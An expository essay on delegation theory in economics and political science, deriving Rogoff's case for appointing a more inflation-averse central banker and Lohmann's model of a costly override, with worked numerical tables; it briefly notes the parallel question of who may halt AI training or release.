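# Appointing a Delegate More Cautious Than Oneself

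## Delegation, and why a promise of caution is hard to keep

In delegation, one person or body, the principal, hands a decision to another, the delegate, who makes it on the principal's behalf. Shareholders delegate to managers, legislatures to agencies, and patients to surgeons. The principal gains time and expertise, but the delegate may pursue its own ends, so the usual advice is to find a delegate who wants what the principal wants. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued for an exception, in which a society can make itself better off by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the society does. A principal that expects to give in to temptation later may want a delegate who will not. Most of the theory and nearly all of the evidence concern central banks, but the same question arises over who should have the power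 to stop the training or release of an AI model.

### The presumption in favour of an ally

The usual advice, which political scientists call the ally principle, is that a principal should choose the delegate whose aims are closest to its own. Suppose a legislature wants policy at 0 on a line, and any agency it appoints will learn facts that the legislature lacks and then bring about the agency's own favourite outcome. The legislature gets the full benefit of the agency's expertise only if that outcome is also 0, and it does worse the further the outcome is from 0. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves a result for a harder case, in which the principal has some information of its own. If the delegate becomes more misaligned, meaning that the range of cases in which the two would decide differently widens, the principal's payoff from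 delegating falls or stays the same.

*Theories of Delegation in Political Science* (Bendor, Glazer and Hammond, 2000; journal version 2001) surveys models in which a boss and a subordinate each pursue their own goals. As Jo (2010) summarises the results in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, the ally principle holds when the candidates are fully informed and differ only in their aims. It can fail when some candidates are abler than others, because an able candidate with different aims may serve the boss better than a less able one who shares the boss's aims.

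Jo adds a less obvious failure. Real agencies have a head and a staff, and overturning the staff's work takes the head time and effort. Say the legislature wants 0, the civil servants want 5, and the head will intervene only if policy is more than 2 units from the head's own position. A head who wants 0 ends up with policy at 2, because the staff push as far as they can without being overruled. A head who wants −2 ends up with policy at 0, so the legislature does best with a head who leans away from the staff. This is an argument for appointing somebody unlike oneself, but it depends on an unruly staff, and the models in the rest of this section treat the delegate as a single decision-maker.

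Evidence on whether legislatures follow the principle is thin. Nobody has a good measure of what agencies want, so researchers mostly test whether Congress or a state legislature delegates more when one party controls both the legislative and executive branches. Jo found that some of the results support the principle and others don't. Theorists have kept the principle but amended it. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) assume the principal is unsure what the delegate wants, and still find that a delegate who agrees with the principal on enough dimensions should have full discretion on all of them.

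### Plans that their own authors abandon

The case for a different sort of delegate starts from the difficulty of keeping a promise, which Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated with houses on a flood plain. Society would rather have no houses there, but once they are built, the sensible course is to protect them with dams and levees. If everyone knew the government would never build the dams, nobody would settle. But people can see that the government will protect them once enough of them have moved in, so they move in, and the army engineers build the levees. A law against building houses there would prevent this, but announcing that there will be no dams would not, because everyone can work out what the government will want to do once the houses are up.

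Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan that is best when announced is no longer the planner's best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott use "consistent" to mean the policy that is best at each moment given what has already happened, so on the flood plain the consistent policy is to build the dams, even though it is the worse policy. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everybody copy it, but if a government were known to do this, there would soon be fewer inventions.

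The planner in these stories has stable preferences and is neither weak-willed nor dishonest. The situation changes because other people have already acted on their expectations. An older literature, which Strotz began in 1956 with work on saving, instead deals with people whose preferences change over time, such as a dieter tempted at midnight. The planner's problem doesn't require a greedy ruler or a divided public. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed that it can arise in a society of identical households. This was surprising because, as *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts, the case for binding a central bank by rules had a gap before 1977. If a policy was desirable, a bank with discretion could simply adopt it.

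### The model

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation, and a one-period version of it will serve for everything that follows. First, wage setters sign contracts on the strength of the inflation they expect, πᵉ. Then a shock u hits employment. Nobody can foresee it when signing; it averages 0 and has variance σ². Last, the policymaker, who has seen the shock, chooses inflation π. Employment ends up above or below its normal level by the gap

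y = π − πᵉ + u.

If inflation turns out higher than the contracts allowed for, real wages fall and firms hire more people. The principal's loss, which it wants to keep small, is

L = χπ² + (y − k)².

The weight χ measures how much the principal minds inflation relative to missing its employment goal, and k, the temptation, is how far above normal it would like to push employment. Even a principal who cares only about households can have a positive k. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, pointed out that income taxes and unemployment benefits leave people working less than would be efficient, so households would gain from higher employment. (Their k is the target unemployment rate as a fraction of the normal rate, so their k = 1 corresponds to k = 0 here.) Governments also have a motive to create surprise inflation because it reduces the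 real value of their debt. In 1981 the United States owed about $1 trillion, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, estimated that each extra 1% of surprise inflation would reduce the real value of that debt by about $10 billion, roughly what the Federal Reserve then raised in a year by creating money.

Suppose the policymaker has discretion, meaning that it chooses afresh once the contracts are signed. Taking πᵉ and u as given, it makes the loss smallest by setting

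π = (πᵉ + k − u)/(1 + χ).

Wage setters can do this sum too. The shock averages zero, so the inflation they expect must satisfy πᵉ = (πᵉ + k)/(1 + χ), and the only solution is πᵉ = k/χ. Putting that back gives

π = k/χ − u/(1 + χ) and y = χu/(1 + χ).

Average inflation is k/χ, but the average employment gap is zero, the same as it would have been with no inflation. This extra average inflation is the inflation bias, which results when the public expects the policymaker to give in.

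Suppose χ = 1 and k = 1, and there are no shocks. If the policymaker promises zero inflation, people believe it, and it keeps the promise, the loss is 1, all from the unmet employment goal. But once people believe the promise, the policymaker does better to break it, since inflation of ½ cuts the loss to ½. Wage setters foresee this and expect ½, which makes ¾ the policymaker's best choice. If they expect ¾, its best choice is ⅞. Expectations settle only at 1, where the policymaker no longer gains from surprising anyone, and the loss is 2. Barro and Gordon's 1983 paper has the same ranking, with successful cheating best, a kept rule second and discretion worst, but a public that understands the game will not be fooled for long.

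Under the formula k/χ, a policymaker who cares a great deal about jobs and little about prices has a small χ, and so gets more inflation but no more jobs. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel prize, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), attributes this entirely to the lack of commitment. If the policymaker could bind itself, average inflation would be zero whatever the value of χ.

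### Why not just bind oneself?

Adding shocks back in, the expected loss under discretion is

k² + k²/χ + χσ²/(1 + χ).

Monetary policy cannot remove the first term. The second is the loss from the inflation bias. The third is the loss from shocks that remains even when the policymaker responds as well as possible, letting each shock fall partly on inflation and partly on employment. An ideal promise would set inflation at −u/(1 + χ), which averages zero and is the best response to every shock. This would remove the second term and leave the third unchanged.

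Ideal promises are hard to write down. Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a talk from 1986, took the example of a constitutional amendment. Its drafters would have to foresee every kind of shock and know how to respond, and he doubted that anybody in 1960 could have said how monetary policy should handle an oil crisis. A vague escape clause invites abuse, while a very detailed one leaves the public unable to check whether the government has complied. That leaves crude rules, such as zero inflation whatever the shock, which gives an expected loss of k² + σ². With χ, k and σ² all equal to 1, the expected loss is 2 under the crude rule and 2.5 under discretion. If σ² rises to 4, the loss is 5 under the rule and 4 under discretion, so large shocks can make the crude rule worse than discretion.

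Reputation might keep a policymaker to a promise of low inflation without any rule. In Barro and Gordon's 1983 model, the public punishes a broken promise by expecting the discretionary rate of inflation for one period. A policymaker who breaks a promise of zero inflation loses as much from the punishment as they gained by cheating, but the loss counts for less because it comes a period later. The threat therefore cannot sustain a promise of zero inflation. It can sustain a promise of some rate between zero and the discretionary rate, and that rate is closer to zero the more patient the policymaker is. I think this is a partial remedy at best, and Rogoff thought reputations fragile because the result depends on the public settling on one set of expectations out of many possible ones.

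### When the like-minded delegate is best

None of this yet favours a cautious delegate over a like-minded one. Set k = 0, so that the principal is content with normal employment. The inflation bias vanishes, and a policymaker with full discretion sets π = −u/(1 + χ), which is just what the ideal promise would have laid down. Now let the principal appoint a delegate whose weight on inflation is χ′ instead of χ. The principal's expected loss becomes

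σ²(χ + χ′²)/(1 + χ′)²,

and it is smallest at χ′ = χ. With χ and σ² both 1, a like-minded delegate costs the principal 0.5. A delegate who minds inflation twice as much costs 0.56, and so does one who minds it half as much. Excess caution is simply another way of getting the response to shocks wrong, and the ally principle holds without qualification. (The result belongs to a one-period model. The Nobel background paper notes that in later models, where expectations about next year affect prices this year, commitment problems remain even without a general inflation bias.)

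So recommending a delegate unlike the principal requires a special reason, and the literature offers three serious ones. The first is the commitment problem, with k above zero, where a delegate who resists temptation lowers what people expect. The second is that a rival may behave differently on learning whom it will face. The third is that a delegate with a different outlook may work harder to gather facts than a like-minded one.

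### Four things "more cautious" can mean

Rogoff's conservative central banker is more cautious in the sense of putting a larger weight on the harm (χ′ > χ in the model). He distinguished this even from patience, which he discussed separately as the case of a central banker with an unusually low discount rate. People confuse three other meanings of caution with his, and these lead to different behaviour.

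A delegate may aim for inflation one point below the principal's target but give the same weight to missing its own target. Average inflation is then one point lower, but the delegate responds to shocks exactly as the principal would. Rogoff's conservative delegate, which puts more weight on inflation than the principal does, also lowers average inflation but lets employment absorb more of each shock.

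Risk aversion in the technical sense concerns how someone ranks a gamble against a sure thing, which is separate from the weight χ they put on inflation. With the squared loss used here, a policymaker finds a coin toss between inflation of 0 and inflation of 2 as bad as a certain 1.41. This figure is the same whether χ is 1 or 100, because the weight multiplies both sides. Making the policymaker more risk averse about inflation requires a more sharply curved loss function. With a fourth power in place of the square, the toss is as bad as a certain 1.68. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results about delegation depend on risk aversion.

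Finally, a delegate can share the principal's aims completely and hold more pessimistic beliefs. Somebody who thinks inflation does twice the damage will set the same policy as somebody who minds the same damage twice as much, so an observer could not tell them apart from a single decision. Evidence that the damage is smaller than feared would distinguish them, because the pessimist would relax the policy and the person who minds the damage more would have no reason to. A difference in beliefs, unlike a difference in weights, also raises the question of whether the principal should trust the delegate's judgment. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers a delegate with the principal's own payoffs and shows that she should hand over every possible decision only if, whenever she learns that the delegate expects some quantity to be at least t, she would come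 to expect that too. Few pessimists would meet this condition. The condition is weaker for a single kind of decision, and in *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) the principal even chooses a delegate whose beliefs differ from hers, because a delegate who is less sure at the outset which action is best will investigate more of them.

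## The case for a more cautious delegate: Rogoff's model

In his 1985 article, Rogoff addressed the commitment problem by changing who makes the decision. Wage setters who see a conservative delegate in charge expect less inflation and sign contracts with smaller pay rises, so the country gets lower inflation and, on average, loses no jobs. But when a shock hits, employment swings further than society would like. The first version of the article, a 1983 Federal Reserve discussion paper, described this trade-off in its subtitle, "Inflation Gains Versus Stabilization Costs".

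The argument works only if the public knows what the delegate wants and the principal cannot take the decision back once wage setters have signed contracts. In his 1986 talk, Rogoff conceded that he had assumed a legislature could hand over the money supply for a while because he lacked a good theory of how legislatures bind themselves. Lohmann's model, in the next section, relaxes that assumption.

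### Deriving the best delegate

Take the one-period model of the previous section and let the principal appoint a delegate who minimises

wπ² + (y − k)², with w = χ + ε.

The delegate wants the same extra employment k as the principal and so feels the same temptation. The only difference is ε, the additional weight on inflation. Wage setters know w and repeat the sum they did before, which now gives expected inflation of k/w. The delegate then sees the shock and sets

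π = k/w − u/(1 + w), which leaves y = wu/(1 + w).

A larger w lowers average inflation from k/χ to k/w. It also means that inflation absorbs only 1/(1 + w) of a shock, and employment absorbs the rest.

The principal judges the outcome by its own weight χ, so its expected loss is

χ[k²/w² + σ²/(1 + w)²] + k² + σ²w²/(1 + w)².

Collecting terms makes this easier to read:

k² + χk²/w² + σ²(χ + w²)/(1 + w)².

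As before, the three terms are the losses from the unmet employment goal, the inflation bias and shocks. The second shrinks as w grows, while the third is smallest when w = χ.

To find the best w, ask how fast each term changes. A small increase in w reduces the cost of the bias at the rate 2χk²/w³ and raises the cost of shocks at the rate 2σ²(w − χ)/(1 + w)³. The principal should keep looking for a more conservative delegate until the two rates are equal, which happens when

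ε = χ(k²/σ²)((1 + w)/w)³.

Since w contains ε, the quickest way to solve the equation is to guess a value of w, work out the right-hand side, add χ to get a new w, and repeat. Even without solving it, we can see that some conservatism always helps, because the right-hand side is positive for every w and so the best ε is above zero. The right-hand side also falls as w rises, while the left-hand side grows without limit, so the two are equal at exactly one finite ε. A delegate who cares only about inflation is therefore never the best choice as long as there are shocks.

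The best delegate is more conservative when the temptation is stronger or the shocks are smaller. With k = 0 the formula gives ε = 0, which is the ally principle again. The article's abstract describes the ideal weight as "large, but finite". In this simplified version the weight is generally finite, but whether it is large depends on the numbers. When shocks are big compared with the temptation, the best delegate is only slightly more conservative than the principal.

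### Why a little conservatism is almost free

Rogoff proved the result with an envelope theorem, which relies on the fact that a function is almost flat near its minimum, so a small move away from the minimum barely raises its value.

A like-minded delegate already responds to each shock exactly as the principal would want, so making it slightly more cautious worsens that response very little, while substantially reducing the excess average inflation. Suppose χ, k and σ² all equal 1 and the delegate's weight on inflation rises from 1 to 1.1. The loss from the inflation bias falls from 1 to 0.826, a gain of 0.174, while the loss from shocks rises from 0.5 to 0.5011. Raising the weight to 1.2 roughly quadruples the damage from shocks, to 0.0041, but the gain is much larger, at 0.306. Economists call the gain first-order because it grows roughly in proportion to the step, and the damage second-order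 because it grows roughly with the square of the step.

A fanatic, meaning a delegate who puts unlimited weight on inflation, keeps average inflation at zero but responds very badly to shocks. Replacing the fanatic with a delegate whose weight is 100 raises the principal's loss from the inflation bias from 0 to 0.0001, but cuts the loss from shocks from 1 to 0.980. So the principal always gains by moving at least slightly in from either extreme.

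The argument depends very little on the particular equations. It requires only that a like-minded delegate handle surprises correctly but get the average wrong, that a fanatic do the opposite, and that the losses change smoothly in between. It shows that the best delegate lies somewhere between the two, but finding exactly where takes calculation.

### The worked example

The table holds χ = k = 1 and varies the size of the shocks. When σ² = 1, a typical shock is as large as the extra employment that tempts the principal. The last column gives the loss if the ideal promise from the previous section were binding.

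| Shock variance σ² | Best weight w | Loss, like-minded delegate | Loss, best conservative | Loss, fanatic | Loss, ideal binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.98 | 2.13 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 4.00 | 3.47 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 16 | 1.33 | 10.00 | 9.73 | 17.00 | 9.00 |

When σ² = 1, the best delegate puts a little over three times as much weight on inflation as the principal does. Average inflation falls from 1 to 0.31. The variance of employment rises from 0.25 to 0.58, but the principal's loss still falls from 2.50 to 1.73.

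In every row, the like-minded delegate's loss is exactly 1 above that of the ideal rule, which is the loss caused by the inflation bias. The best conservative removes about nine tenths of this excess when σ² = 0.25, three quarters when σ² = 1, about half when σ² = 4 and only a quarter when σ² = 16. When shocks are large, appointing a conservative is therefore a weak substitute for being able to commit to the ideal rule.

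The fanatic always delivers zero inflation, so appointing one has the same effect as the crude rule of the previous section. The principal's expected loss is the same under the fanatic and the like-minded delegate when σ² = k²(1 + χ)/χ, which is 2 in this example. Above that level, a principal who chooses a delegate who is far too cautious can end up worse off than with a like-minded one. Too much caution does much less harm when shocks are small. With σ² = 0.25, the expected loss is only 0.03 higher under the fanatic than under the best conservative.

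### Regret after the appointment

The principal will often dislike what its delegate does. Suppose σ² = 1 and the delegate has the best weight of 3.24, so wage setters expect inflation of 0.31. If a bad shock of −1 arrives, the delegate sets inflation at 0.54 and employment falls to 0.76 below normal. If the principal could choose at that moment, it would set inflation at 1.15, which would leave employment only 0.15 below normal and cut its loss from 3.41 to 2.67. Even without a shock, it would prefer inflation of 0.65 to the delegate's 0.31.

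Rogoff expected politicians to complain about the central banker they appointed. Once people have set their inflation expectations, Congress sincerely wants the banker to inflate more, and it may complain that interest rates are too high. But it will reappoint the same person, because people will expect lower inflation if they expect that banker to serve another term. Politicians' complaints are therefore poor evidence that they chose the wrong person. They are also poor evidence that the choice was good, since a banker who was too averse to inflation would provoke even more complaints.

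Rogoff illustrates the danger of a central banker who is too cautious with a country that needs to prepare for war and has a large debt fixed in money terms. Inflation would reduce the real value of the debt and free revenue for the army, but a central banker who cares only about inflation would refuse to allow it. In cases like this, the surprise is so large that the principal would give up a great deal of credibility to be rid of the delegate's caution, which makes an override attractive.

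### Strict targets and loose ones

The conservative banker is one half of Rogoff's argument about intermediate monetary targets, which the title of his article refers to. An intermediate target is a variable that a central bank undertakes to steer as a stand-in for what society ultimately wants. As Giavazzi and Pagano (1988) recount Rogoff's proposal, rewards and punishments could give the bank a reason to hold down the growth of a variable such as the price level, the money supply or nominal GNP (the money value of everything the country produces).

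In the one-period model, penalising a banker for missing an inflation target has the same effect as appointing a more conservative one. Suppose the principal can find only a like-minded banker, but can impose a penalty of tπ² for missing a target of zero inflation. The banker now minimises (χ + t)π² + (y − k)², as a conservative with w = χ + t would. So t plays the part of ε, and its best value is the best ε. Setting t to zero leaves the bank with complete discretion, while a very large t forces it to hit the target whatever happens. The best t lies between these extremes, for the same reason that the best delegate is neither like-minded nor a fanatic.

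Rogoff also offered the analysis as a way to choose among targets. The penalty could instead fall on π + y, which is roughly the growth of nominal income if output moves one for one with employment. A bank that had to hit this target exactly would split a shock of −1 evenly, with inflation up by ½ and employment down by ½. A principal with χ = 1 would choose the same split, so in this unusual case a strict target does as well as the ideal rule. But a principal with χ = 2 wants inflation to absorb only a third of the shock. For that principal, the loss from shocks is 0.75σ² under a strict income target, σ² under strict zero inflation and 0.67σ² under the ideal rule. The strict income target is better than strict zero inflation, but enforcing it loosely is better still. Strict adherence is best only if the target divides shocks exactly as the principal would.

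Giavazzi and Pagano applied the same reasoning to exchange rates. Members of the European Monetary System fixed their exchange rates against each other, except at occasional realignments. The fixed rate served as the nominal target for a government with a reputation for inflation. Giavazzi and Pagano looked for the conditions under which the gain in credibility outweighs the losses from the peg.

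### If the public cannot see what the delegate wants

Matthew Canzoneri objected that nobody can be certain of a central banker's preferences, so appointing a conservative would not change expectations. Rogoff replied that the public only needs to be able to sort candidates into groups and believe that some groups contain more conservatives than others. A candidate's career choices, past statements and even friendships with bankers are evidence of their preferences, much as a politician's record is.

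To check the reply with numbers, let χ = k = σ² = 1 again, and suppose that half the candidates from a certain background have the weight 3.24 while the other half are like-minded. Wage setters can't tell which kind they have, so they expect inflation of 0.58. If the appointee is conservative, inflation averages only 0.37, and employment averages 0.21 below normal because contracts allowed for more inflation. If the appointee is like-minded, employment averages 0.21 above normal. The principal's average loss across both kinds is about 2.00, which is worse than the 1.73 it would get from a delegate known to be conservative but better than the 2.50 it would get from one known to be like-minded.

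So Canzoneri's objection reduces the benefit without eliminating it. It also adds a drawback missing from the basic model, since a conservative whom people doubt has to produce a period of low employment. An appointing body therefore has a reason to prefer a candidate with a long public record of caution over an equally cautious but unknown one.

### If the delegate is unsure what its actions will do

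A central bank may also be uncertain about its own tools. In 1967 William Brainard argued that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly its tools work should use them more gently. This looks like conservatism, so a cautious but like-minded delegate might seem to make a conservative one unnecessary.

Suppose the bank aims for inflation of i and actually gets si, where s averages 1 and has variance v. Large interventions now produce large errors, which the bank dislikes, so it holds back. Average inflation becomes

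k/(w + v(1 + w)),

which is below k/w whenever v is positive. With χ = k = σ² = 1 and v = 0.25, average inflation under a like-minded delegate falls from 1 to 0.67, and the principal's loss falls from 2.50 to 2.27. Oddly, the principal is better off when its delegate knows less about its own instruments, because wage setters can work out that an unsure bank will be less tempted to try anything.

The best conservative delegate still reduces the loss by 0.47, to 1.79, compared with a reduction of 0.77 when the bank controls inflation perfectly. The principal would also respond cautiously to uncertainty, so this caution does not distort the handling of shocks. Extra weight on inflation does distort it, but near w = χ the distortion is so small that the envelope argument still holds.

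More uncertainty calls for a more conservative delegate if the best one was already conservative enough, and for a less conservative one otherwise. The threshold is w = 3χ + 2v/(1 + v), or roughly three times the principal's own weight. When σ² = 4, the best weight is below the threshold and falls from 1.89 to 1.82 as v rises from 0 to 0.25. Shocks are the main problem in that economy, and the bank's hesitancy has already left employment more exposed to them, so the principal chooses a less conservative delegate to restore some of the protection. When σ² = 0.25, the inflation bias is the main problem, and the best weight is above the threshold and rises from 6.98 to 7.47.

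Uncertainty also allows for a different kind of cautious delegate, one who dislikes unpredictability in general. Such a delegate might share the principal's preferences about average inflation and average employment but mind the variability of both ten times as much, keeping the principal's relative weights on the two. With v = 0.25, this delegate would produce average inflation of only 0.17 and would still divide every shock between inflation and employment exactly as the principal wants. A still stronger dislike of variability would bring the inflation bias as close to zero as one likes. In theory, this delegate is better than Rogoff's conservative. But the approach fails entirely if the bank has perfect control of inflation, since inflating then adds no variability, and it is hard to see how an appointing body could recognise such a person from their record.

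### Conservatism without a temptation

The argument so far depends on k being above zero, which some people who know central banks well doubt. Clarida, Galí and Gertler (1999), in *The Science of Monetary Policy*, report that Alan Blinder, who had served on the Federal Reserve Board, found no support there for pushing output above its natural rate. Bennett McCallum argued that any rational central bank would see the long-run cost of misleading the public and refrain. His argument has to rely on reputation, because in the one-period model the policymaker understands the situation perfectly and inflates anyway. Blinder's point is more damaging, because if policymakers behave as though k = 0, there is no inflation bias for a conservative to remove.

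Clarida and colleagues found another reason to appoint one. In the New Keynesian models that became standard in the 1990s, firms change their prices only now and then, so a firm setting a price today cares about inflation during the months before it can change the price again. Inflation in each period is then

λ × (output gap) + β × (inflation expected next period) + (cost shock).

The output gap is how far output is above its natural level, λ measures how strongly this gap pushes up prices, and β is slightly below 1. A cost shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, raises inflation directly, and a fraction ρ of it carries over into the next period.

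A bank with discretion takes expectations as given, so it calculates that reducing output by 1% lowers inflation by λ. But if firms know that the bank will keep holding output down for as long as the shock lasts, they will expect less inflation next period and raise their prices less today. If the bank could commit to this response, each 1% of lost output would lower inflation by λ/(1 − βρ), which is almost twice as much when β = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5.

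Fighting inflation therefore requires a smaller loss of output than a like-minded bank believes, so such a bank does too little of it. The principal should appoint a delegate whose weight on inflation, relative to output, is the principal's weight divided by (1 − βρ). In this example, that is about twice the principal's weight. Under discretion, this delegate does exactly what the best simple commitment would require, whereas Rogoff's conservative delegate with k > 0 always falls short of the ideal rule. A simple commitment is a rule under which the output gap depends only on the current cost shock, and a bank that could commit to a more elaborate rule would do better still.

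Suppose λ = 1 and the principal puts equal weights on inflation and output. For each unit of variance in the cost shock, the loss is 0.88 under a like-minded delegate, 0.80 under the best conservative and 1.00 under a fanatic. Clarida and colleagues also warn that in the classic case with k > 0, appointing an extremist could leave society worse off.

The result requires persistent shocks. If ρ = 0, then λ/(1 − βρ) equals λ, a firm response cannot influence expectations, and the best delegate among those following simple rules is a like-minded one. So when k = 0, the ally principle holds for brief shocks but fails for persistent ones, whereas the previous section found that it held without qualification. The failure is still a commitment problem, because the bank would like firms to believe that it will be tough next period but will prefer not to be when the time comes.

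### What a lack of commitment costs

A conservative delegate is worth having only if the problem it addresses does serious harm. Rogoff returned to the question forty years later with three co-authors. *Monetary Policy without Commitment* (Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, 2025) models a central bank that shares society's aims exactly and chooses the best policy afresh in every period. Monopoly power and payroll taxes keep employment below its efficient level, so the bank is tempted to stimulate the economy, much as the policymaker is in the one-period model because of k. Inflation does harm because it creates a gap between recently changed prices and older ones, so the economy makes too much of some goods and too little of others.

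In their main exercise, Afrouzi and colleagues choose a payroll-tax rate that gives 2% annual inflation, then raise it slightly and permanently. Raising the rate from −0.1427 to −0.1423 increases long-run inflation to 6%. (The rates are negative because firms receive a subsidy, though it is too small to offset their monopoly power.) Inflation first jumps to 6.6% and takes seven months to come within a quarter of a percentage point of 6%. The change harms households as much as permanently losing about 0.5% of their consumption. It would have done them almost no harm if the bank had been bound to a 2% target.

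These effects are large for such a tiny cause because firms in the model look far ahead when they set prices. Even high inflation therefore does little to raise employment in the long run, and inflation has to rise a long way before the bank stops wanting more. Afrouzi and colleagues point out that if steady inflation raised employment more, both the shift in inflation and the value of commitment would be smaller.

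A conservative delegate could also recover at most the 0.5% in that setting, and probably less in a real economy. The model contains one unexpected, permanent change and no recurring shocks. This corresponds to the case in the worked example where σ² is close to zero, so the best ε grows without limit and a strict target sacrifices nothing. With recurring shocks, such as the oil crises and wars that worried Rogoff in 1986, a strict target has a drawback, and the principal must again settle for a delegate only somewhat more cautious than itself. Afrouzi and colleagues do not calculate how much of the 0.5% such a delegate would recover.

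## The case for keeping a costly override: Lohmann's model

In Rogoff's model, the principal cannot take the decision back from the delegate, however large the shock. Susanne Lohmann dropped that assumption in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). Her principal still appoints a conservative delegate but can overrule or dismiss the delegate at a cost, c. This cost might consist of lost votes, higher inflation expectations in later years or a long fight in parliament.

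### The threat and the delegate's reply

The principal moves first, choosing the delegate's weight w and the override cost c. Wage setters then form their expectation πᵉ and sign contracts. The shock u arrives, and both the principal and the delegate see it. The delegate proposes an inflation rate, and the principal either accepts it or incurs c and sets inflation itself.

The way to solve this is to start from the last move. Write z for πᵉ + k − u, the rate of inflation that would bring employment all the way to the principal's goal. The principal's own choice would be z/(1 + χ), and the delegate's would be z/(1 + w), which is closer to zero. At any other rate π, the principal's loss exceeds its minimum by

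(1 + χ)(π − z/(1 + χ))².

The principal gains from overriding the delegate only if the delegate's decision would leave the principal with a loss more than c above the minimum. The principal therefore tolerates any decision within √(c/(1 + χ)) of its own optimum.

The gap between the two favourite rates is |z|ε/((1 + χ)(1 + w)), where ε is the delegate's extra weight on inflation. As long as the gap is smaller than the principal's tolerance, the delegate can do as it likes. This is the case when

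|πᵉ + k − u| < √(c(1 + χ))(1 + w)/ε.

Beyond that point, the delegate's favourite rate would provoke an override, and the principal would set z/(1 + χ). The delegate prefers any rate between the two favourites to that outcome. So it moves towards the principal just far enough to make an override not worth the cost, and stops there. (A principal who is exactly indifferent is assumed to accept.)

Because of this accommodation, the principal never uses the override or incurs the cost c. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, summed up the central banker's behaviour as giving in "not all the time, and not all the way, but some".

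### A bad shock, step by step

With χ = k = c = 1 and the delegate from the worked example (w = 3.24), the principal tolerates a difference of up to 0.71 from its own preferred rate, and the delegate acts freely while |z| is below 2.68. If πᵉ stays at 0.31, its value without an override, the delegate gives way when u is below about −1.4 or above about 4.0.

The thresholds are asymmetric because of the temptation k. With no shock, z is 1.31, and the principal already wants more inflation than the delegate does. A bad shock widens that disagreement, whereas a good shock has to cancel it before the principal can want less inflation than the delegate.

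Suppose a shock of −2 arrives. The delegate prefers inflation of 0.78 and the principal prefers 1.65. To avoid being overridden, the delegate sets 0.95. Employment falls to 1.36 below normal, compared with 1.53 if the delegate had ignored the threat of override and 0.65 if the principal had decided. The principal's loss is 6.47, exactly what it would be if the principal overrode the delegate and bore the override cost of 1. Without the threat, the loss would have been 7.00.

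However bad the shock, the delegate stays 0.71 below the rate that the principal wants, but beyond the thresholds it responds to each further unit of shock as the principal would. Inflation absorbs 24% of a shock inside the thresholds and half of any addition beyond them. Rozsypal (2013), in *The Optimal Monetary Policy Rule*, cites this as a case where a bank's responses are uneven although the economy is linear and everyone's losses are quadratic. Economists sometimes infer from uneven responses that a central bank minds recessions more than booms, and that inference could be wrong.

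The figures so far ignore the effect of overrides on expected inflation. Wage setters know that the delegate will give way in bad times, nearly always by allowing more inflation, so πᵉ rises. A higher πᵉ moves the thresholds, which changes πᵉ again. There is generally no simple formula for the result, so it has to be found numerically, using an assumption about how often shocks of each size occur. If shocks follow a normal distribution with σ² = 1, πᵉ rises only from 0.309 to 0.323, the thresholds are −1.35 and 4.00, and the delegate gives way about 9% of the time.

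### How large the cost should be

If c = 0, the principal tolerates no difference, so any delegate must set the rate that the principal wants at that moment. Wage setters foresee this, so the whole inflation bias returns no matter whom the principal appointed. If c is infinite, the delegate never has to give way, and the model is Rogoff's.

The best cost lies between the two. Raising the cost slightly above zero does a lot of good, because the tolerance grows with the square root of c. When c is 0.01, the delegate may differ from the principal by up to 0.07. It usually differs by nearly that much, which lowers average inflation noticeably, while the principal loses at most 0.01 from the difference. This is the same envelope argument as in Rogoff's model.

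An infinite override cost is also a mistake if very large shocks can happen. Extra inflation in a crisis raises πᵉ, and the harm from that depends on how much inflation is added on average, whatever the cause. The gain from the same extra inflation grows with the gap between what the principal wants and what the delegate would do, so for a large enough shock the gain exceeds the harm.

The table gives the principal's expected loss under Rogoff's best delegate and under a fanatic who cares only about inflation, with χ = k = σ² = 1 and normally distributed shocks.

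| Override cost c | Loss, delegate with w = 3.24 | Loss, fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| Infinite | 1.73 | 2.00 |

The override is worth very little here when the delegate is well chosen. It reduces the principal's loss from 1.735 to about 1.718 at best, because normal shocks are rarely large enough for the threat to matter. The gain would be greater if there were occasional wars and panics. At c = 1, the threat reduces the principal's loss by about 0.5 when the shock is −2 and by about 6.5 when it is −6.

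The override is worth much more when the delegate is too cautious. The principal's loss is 2.00 with a fanatic whom nobody can overrule, but it falls to 1.69 if the principal can overrule the fanatic at a cost of 0.5, which is lower than the loss under Rogoff's best delegate without an override. Because a principal can't measure a candidate's w precisely, an override at a moderate cost makes it safer to err on the side of caution in the appointment. It also lets the principal trade a delegate's caution against its security in office. *The Trade Off Between Central Bank Independence and Conservativeness* (Eijffinger and Hoeberichts, 1996) traces that choice to economic and political conditions.

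Even the best figure in the table is well above the 1.50 that the ideal promise would give. Rozsypal notes that Lohmann's arrangement neither removes the inflation bias completely nor divides shocks as society would like.

Some evidence suggests that real override costs are too high in a crisis. Hansen, in *The Economic Consequences of Banking Crises*, finds that banking crises bring larger rises in unemployment and larger falls in lending and share prices where the central bank is more independent. He attributes this to a narrow focus on inflation. That is consistent with a delegate who has no reason to give way, but legal independence is only a rough proxy for c. A central bank may also respond weakly to failing banks because it considers them another agency's responsibility.

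### What each side has to know

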